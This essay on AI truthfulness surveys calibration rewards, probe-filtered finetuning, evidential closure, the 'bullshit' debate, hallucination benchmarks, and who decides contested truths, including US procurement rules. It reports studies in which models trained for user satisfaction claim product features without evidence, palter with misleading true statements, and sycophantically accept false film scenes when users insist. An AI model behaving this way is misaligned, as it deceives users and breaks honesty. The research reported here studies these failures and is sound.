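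A developer could also reward a model for reporting how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mehul Damani and colleagues on training models to reason about their uncertainty, using rewards that go beyond right and wrong. The Brier score, the penalty in Joyce's theorem about credences, shows how such a reward can work. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the square of the difference between its stated confidence *q* and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

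*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

The part in brackets is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. For example, if that chance is 20%, the model loses 0.65 points on average by claiming 90% confidence, but only 0.16 by claiming 20%. The point for a correct answer is also necessary, because without it the model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing.

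Song and colleagues, cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), warn that reinforcement learning that ignores uncertainty can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

Users also need to know how uncertain the model is. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", people who believe it will be wrong 30% of the time.

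### Finetuning on what the model already represents

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that finetuning a model on its own writing, after removing the claims that a probe on its activations labels as false, can make the model more truthful than finetuning it on verified facts.

The researchers used three open models with about seven billion weights each. They had each model write ten texts about every person, book, film or medical term in a training set, then split the texts into single claims. They removed doubtful claims using either a program that compared each claim with a Wikipedia text or a probe on the model's activations, and merged the remaining claims into new training texts. If no claims remained, the training text became a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" that person.

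They then asked the finetuned models for biographies of other people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| The model's own text, filtered with Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| The model's own text, filtered with the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

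This fits earlier findings by Gekhman and colleagues that finetuning on correct but unfamiliar facts can increase hallucinations. One explanation is that finetuning teaches a habit as well as facts. If the training text gives a birthplace the model has never learned, the model can lower its penalty by becoming more willing to name birthplaces it doesn't know. If the text contains only claims the model already represents as true, the model can learn to write only such claims.

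The models became more accurate partly by writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to 10 or 11, and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. By a rough calculation, a typical biography went from 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported. A user who wanted detail would have lost more than half of the supported claims. But the models finetuned on Wikipedia also wrote short biographies, and the researchers matched the amount of text in the different training sets, so brevity doesn't explain the differences among them.

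The method still needs an outside grader, because the researchers trained the probes on labels from the Wikipedia check. The test also counted a true claim as an error if the Wikipedia article didn't mention it.

The study counted a claim about a book or film as correct if it agreed with Wikipedia's plot summary, so this part tested truth within a story. Finetuning Llama 2 on the summaries reduced its accuracy from 47.4% to 25.8%, while finetuning it on its own text with the probe raised its accuracy to 59.2%. But the researchers trained a separate probe for plots, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the same marker for truth in stories and in reality.

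### Asserting only what the evidence supports

A stricter proposal is to block every statement for which a model has no evidence. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) calls a model faithful if its statements follow from its evidence, and factual if that evidence is also correct. Evidential closure requires every statement to mean the same as a claim for which the model has evidence. On this account, two sentences mean the same if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

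Suppose the evidence contains only the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". The model could then write "1932 was the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened". It couldn't write that the bridge opened in March 1932, even though it did, because the evidence doesn't give the month.

Bouyamourn calls the method Learn-Babble-Prune. The model learns to recognise paraphrases, generates candidate sentences, and discards any that don't paraphrase something in its evidence. The evidence could be documents or sensor readings. If it were sensor readings, the model would also have to learn which sentences describe which readings.

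Bouyamourn argues that training a model on verified text doesn't guarantee that the new sentences it writes are true, because a sentence can closely resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

This is right that there is no guarantee, but text can still contain information about truth. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers developed a marker for truth without labels.

The paraphrase test also rejects some valid inferences. If the evidence includes the opening dates of the Harbour Bridge and the Sydney Opera House, it follows that the bridge is older. That claim is therefore faithful by Bouyamourn's definition, but it doesn't paraphrase either date. The result also depends on what evidence someone chooses. If it includes the Sherlock Holmes stories, the claim that Holmes lived in Baker Street will pass the test, even though Holmes is fictional.

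### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

In a 1986 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it. A student who bluffs through an essay without doing the reading may not care whether a sentence is true, as long as it sounds knowledgeable. The sentence may even be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshitters need not deceive us about the facts or their beliefs, but necessarily try to deceive us about what they are up to.

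In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program tries to perceive the world and fails, whereas its designers built it to produce convincing text. They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to truth, and "hard" if the speaker also wants to mislead people about the speaker's own aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and may produce the hard kind if it has intentions.

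Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to calling a machine's output "bullshit", a term it describes as a "moral-linguistic" category. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu keep the word but define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at which outcomes a system prioritises and how it represents reality, and treats these as working equivalents of intentions and beliefs.

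The argument from design is also weaker than it looks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that natural selection didn't design brains to find the truth either, but people often care about it. Raters sometimes notice errors and mark them down, so DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no effect on the reward in training with human feedback. A model that guesses under right-or-wrong grading still has an incentive to be right, since it gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it knew the answer or guessed.

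Whether a particular model is indifferent to truth is therefore a question for experiments. Liang and colleagues measure this with a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. Suppose a shopping assistant gives four statements about a phone probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the two likely statements and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the opposite, *r* is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because a systematic liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it affirms the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the two in between, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

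Liang and colleagues tested models in a simulated shop, where a user wants a product with a certain feature. The model has evidence that the product has the feature, evidence that it doesn't, or no evidence either way. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after training it with rewards for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the product had the feature.

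| The model's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. It did not seem to have become much more confused about the products, and they concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth. This resembles the human simulator, except that the model learned to say what would please a customer instead of what a grader would believe.

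The result doesn't show that all human feedback has this effect. The model was rewarded for satisfying shoppers immediately, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which human feedback reduced hallucinations. Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect measure of belief, because they are outputs too, which training may change. The index is undefined for an assistant that says yes to everything, perhaps the plainest case of bullshit, because a correlation requires claims that vary.

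Liang and colleagues also found that training with human feedback increased paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might tell an investor that a fund has had strong returns but leave out its high risks. A grader who checked only whether each sentence was true would approve this answer.

### How often do models still make things up?

The answer depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. With web search, GPT-5 correctly answered 95.1% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so Fan and colleagues wrote 950 harder questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. They told the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination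 if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge looked for made-up software packages and functions.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research questions and medical guidelines, but it slightly increased GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate in programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%. On research questions with search, only 7.0% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference, but the cited source didn't support 29.5% of them. Bouyamourn's method is meant to prevent unsupported claims like these.

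Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers later in the same conversation. In a separate test with short questions, the models often declined to answer about artworks and research papers that Fan and colleagues had made up, but tended to give false answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real work leaves some trace in the training text, which makes a guess more likely to succeed.

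These rates don't estimate how often the models make false statements in everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and a true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it. The judge also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

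Users can also lead a model into asserting something it has just identified as false. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this with films and novels in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* They asked each model to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films, and later showed it the statements without the labels and asked which were true. Finally, a simulated user told the model that the two false statements described the user's favourite scenes.

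| Model | Sorted its own statements correctly | Accepted the false scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Claude Opus 4 sorted 93.4% of its statements correctly and rarely accepted the false scenes. Gemini told a user who named a scene that doesn't exist in the Indian film *3 Idiots* that it was a "fantastic choice". The models could mostly tell what was true in a story, but some abandoned that judgement when a user enthusiastically contradicted it. Dutta and colleagues had no independent answer key, so some of the supposedly false scenes may have been real.

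The researchers also asked the models about a "scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, and estimated that 11.6% of the films contain one. GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 46.1% of the films at first, and in 67.9% after the user insisted. Claude Opus 4 did so in 7.8% at first and 9.2% after the user insisted. Both of its figures are below the estimated true share, so it probably missed some real references. The study didn't examine how the companies had trained these models, so it can't show whether rewards for pleasing users caused the difference.

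*HalluWorld* (May 2026) tested somewhat newer models in artificial worlds with known contents, so the correct answers don't depend on a website or a human judge. On its twelve hardest settings, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 17.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8%, both with reasoning. OpenAI's older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5%. Opus's rate ranged from 0% in one setting to 46.1% in another. The researchers chose settings in which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time, so these averages are higher than they would be over the whole test. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 since May, so these figures don't show whether the assistants of late 2026 make fewer mistakes.

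## Who settles what counts as true when people disagree?

*HalluWorld* could mark every answer because it built its own worlds. Nobody has an answer key for whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart, or whether Jesus rose from the dead. A developer still has to decide how to grade a model's answers to these questions, and at least one government has begun to set its own terms.

### What would a label record?

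Scientists disagree about whether wine protects the heart. Many studies have found less heart disease in moderate drinkers than in people who don't drink. But some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were already ill, and studies that use genetic differences to avoid this problem have mostly found no benefit. Wine's effect on the heart presumably doesn't depend on what researchers think, but a truth label would record what the evidence, or most experts, supported on a certain date. "Unsettled" fits as a label if it describes the state of the research.

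More research wouldn't settle whether a man of 180 cm is tall, because "tall" is vague. Annotators can label the claim true for a man of 210 cm and false for one of 150 cm, but at 180 cm the label would record only how they use the word. Some philosophers think a borderline claim is neither true nor false, others that it is true to a degree, and a few that there is a sharp boundary nobody can discover. A developer can avoid the question by recording the share of annotators who would call the man tall, or by training the model to give his height.

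A grader can label a forecast, such as rain in Sydney tomorrow, "unsettled" today and change the label to "true" or "false" tomorrow night. But if the model gives a 70% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one shows that it was wrong. The grader has to check the model's calibration over many such forecasts.

A true-or-false label on "eating meat is wrong" would record the annotators' moral views. Some philosophers think the claim is true or false regardless of anyone's views. Others think it expresses an attitude, or is true only relative to a moral code, in which case there may be nothing to settle. A pluralist about truth could call it true if it fits our considered moral judgements, but those differ from person to person. But nearly everyone accepts that torturing people for fun is wrong, and a developer can train a model to agree without a theory of ethics. Moral disputes also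 involve factual questions that can be labelled separately, such as whether fish feel pain.

Labels on aesthetic claims depend even more on the annotators. A label on "Bach's music is better than Vivaldi's" would mostly record the annotators' taste, though critics can give reasons for their own. The claim that Vivaldi wrote more operas than Bach is an ordinary factual one.

Most Christians who say that Jesus rose from the dead mean that it happened, so the claim can be true or false. But a grader can't settle it with evidence that Christians and atheists both accept, so either label would reflect the grader's own religion or lack of one. The label "unsettled" isn't neutral either, because devout believers and convinced atheists both reject it. A claim about the belief, such as "most Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead", is much easier to label.

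### Standards and judges

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to judge the truthfulness of AI systems. An adjudication body would rule on a particular statement after someone challenged it. A certification body would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Companies could set up these bodies, a government could create them by law, or the two could share the work.

Some researchers think AI needs its own rules because the rules against human lying often depend on intent to deceive, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine. Companies are also restrained partly because their employees can be personally liable for lies, whereas an AI system can't be. One system could also tell personalised lies to millions of people. High standards might be less of a burden for AI than for people, since a machine's freedom to lie matters less and much of the checking could be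 automatic.

Evans and colleagues prefer to judge a statement itself, by asking whether it is a negligent falsehood, meaning an error that the system should have caught. They also considered banning only falsehoods that cause damage, but someone would then have to trace the effects of each statement, and would miss victims who never discovered the deception. The negligence standard would not rule out many disputed claims. For example, a model's statement that wine probably doesn't protect the heart may turn out to be wrong, but it isn't negligent on present evidence.

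Any such body would make mistakes. Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that its idea of truth could harden by accident until people stopped correcting it. They suggest three safeguards:

- AI systems should be free to propose alternative theories, as long as they remain truthful.
- Adjudicators should not tie themselves closely to their earlier rulings.
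- Rules for AI should not spill over into limits on what people may say.

If such a body had existed in 1950, when most geologists rejected continental drift, it might well have ruled that "the continents drift" was a negligent falsehood. With these safeguards, a model could still have written that drift would explain why the coasts of Africa and South America match, and the adjudicators could have changed their ruling as evidence accumulated. The safeguards would protect less against capture, because whoever controlled the body would also decide how to apply them.

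### Whose labels?

Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, argue that truth in AI is social, cultural and political as well as technical. Their main example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, before ChatGPT. Its training text included posts from Reddit, where each community can have its own version of the truth. OpenAI then collected prompts from early users, who were probably more technical and better off than most people, and had 40 English-speaking workers choose the best answers. The workers disagreed a good deal. Munn and colleagues argue that the model blends these conflicting sources into confident statements, so users see no sign of the disagreement.

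Weidinger and colleagues cite related arguments from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy. Standpoint theorists hold that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people with little power often notice things the powerful miss. For example, a factory's managers may believe its machines are safe, while its workers have seen several near accidents. If a developer asks only the managers, the claim that the machines are safe will be labeled "true".

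A realist, who thinks the facts don't depend on what people call true, can accept nearly all of this. The machines are dangerous no matter who does the labelling, so the managers' label is wrong. Standpoint theorists have good reason to agree, since their point is that the workers noticed a real danger.

Munn and colleagues' own examples also fit the realist view. They cite a study in which a model often answered "America" when the right answer was Namibia, a rarer word in its training text. They also point out that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. These are failures only if there is a right answer that the common opinion missed. The disagreement among OpenAI's workers is harder to interpret. They were judging whether answers were helpful and harmless as well as truthful, so they could have agreed on the facts and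 still preferred different answers.

A developer who accepts realism still has to choose who writes the labels. If labels can be wrong, that choice matters, because people with similar lives may share a mistake that none of them notices.

### Rating the news

A developer could try to avoid ruling on individual claims by relying on reputable sources, but then somebody has to rate the sources. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared models' trust in news brands with the ratings of the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and changed only the name of the newspaper or broadcaster at the top. Then they asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and calculated

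credibility = ln[P(yes) / P(no)].

For the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the New York Times scored 6.32, so "yes" was about 556 times as probable as "no". The National Enquirer, an American tabloid, scored −4.59, so "no" was about 98 times as probable as "yes". The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated with the website's at 0.88, but with so few outlets this estimate is rough, and its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The researchers had also picked four outlets with high credibility and four with low, which makes agreement easier. Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used many more sites, found a much weaker match.

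Liao and Cao then varied the quality of the articles. The model still tended to call a respected outlet credible when the article relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording, and to reject a tabloid when the article was well sourced. The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. The name counted for more in five of the seven models they tested. The question was about the source, and one article is limited evidence about a whole newspaper, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's effect by 89%.

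In their ethics statement, Liao and Cao call the website's rating "itself contested and Anglophone-centric", and they treat the correlation as agreement with one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. Elsewhere they call the same rating "ground truth". They also count it as an error that the model rates the Daily Mail as more trustworthy than the Daily Mirror, but this is an error only if the website is right to rank them the other way round.

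### The US government's attempt

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on which language models federal agencies may buy. One of the two principles in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), "truth-seeking", requires models to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

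"Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

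The order's examples go beyond factual errors. In one, an image model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, which is inaccurate in a picture meant as history. In another, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral claim. The order also lists unconscious bias as a DEI concept, although whether people have unconscious biases is partly a question for psychologists. A model that answered that question by citing research could be truthful and still seem ideological to the buyer.

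Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on how agencies should apply the order. He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI", and he didn't prescribe a test for truth. Agencies must collect documents from vendors, such as a summary of the model and an acceptable use policy, and give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

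The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, changed its contract terms repeatedly in 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles and named DEI as a dogma. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to ensure that their systems complied. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the final version calls only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

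In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

The new terms have applied to new solicitations since 19 October 2026. As of mid-November, the process of making them a formal rule was still separate, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

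The Defense Department kept more of the original wording. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes October 2026 guidance that retains both principles and calls compliance mandatory, but lets officials adapt the contract language. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to written notice of a model's answer that seems to break the rules. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly.

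Under these terms the government also judges the answers of the models it buys, whereas Evans and colleagues proposed that specialised bodies do this. The terms cover only what the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But some companies may prefer to maintain a single version, in which case the government's view of what is ideological could affect other users.

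### Three answers about wine

Suppose a user asks whether a glass of red wine a day will protect their heart. The table shows what a model might say under three policies for contested claims.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Assert the best-supported view | Probably not. The benefit in older studies seems to come mostly from other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers. |
| Attribute views to their holders | Many older studies found less heart disease in moderate drinkers. Researchers who use genetic data have mostly found no benefit, but some experts still think a small one is possible. |
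| Abstain | Researchers disagree about this, so I can't say. |

The assertion is the most useful to someone deciding what to drink, and the word "probably" shows that it is uncertain. But the developer needs a way to decide which view is best supported, and may decide wrongly. For example, a model with the same policy in the 1990s might have recommended the wine.

Attributing a disputed claim to the people who hold it is safer than asserting it, because "some experts think a small benefit is possible" can be true even if there is no benefit, just as a claim about the Holmes stories can be true although Holmes never existed. A grader can check the attribution by reading what the experts wrote. But a list of views can mislead even when every item is accurate. If a model reported only that some people think the Earth is round and others think it is flat, a reader might conclude that the question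 was open. To avoid this, the model has to indicate how well the evidence supports each view, so the developer still has to judge the evidence.

A model that abstains can't give a wrong answer about wine, but it withholds evidence that the user could have weighed. It also needs a rule for which disputes are serious enough to justify abstaining. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing that smoking causes lung cancer, and a model that abstained whenever somebody objected would not have answered smokers who asked about the risk.

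A good answer to the wine question could combine assertion and attribution by saying that a benefit is unlikely and that some experts disagree. Attribution alone is better for the resurrection, because a grader has no agreed evidence to use and the user can learn what Christians, Muslims and atheists believe and why. Abstention makes most sense when the model has no evidence or informed opinion to report, as with tomorrow's coin toss.
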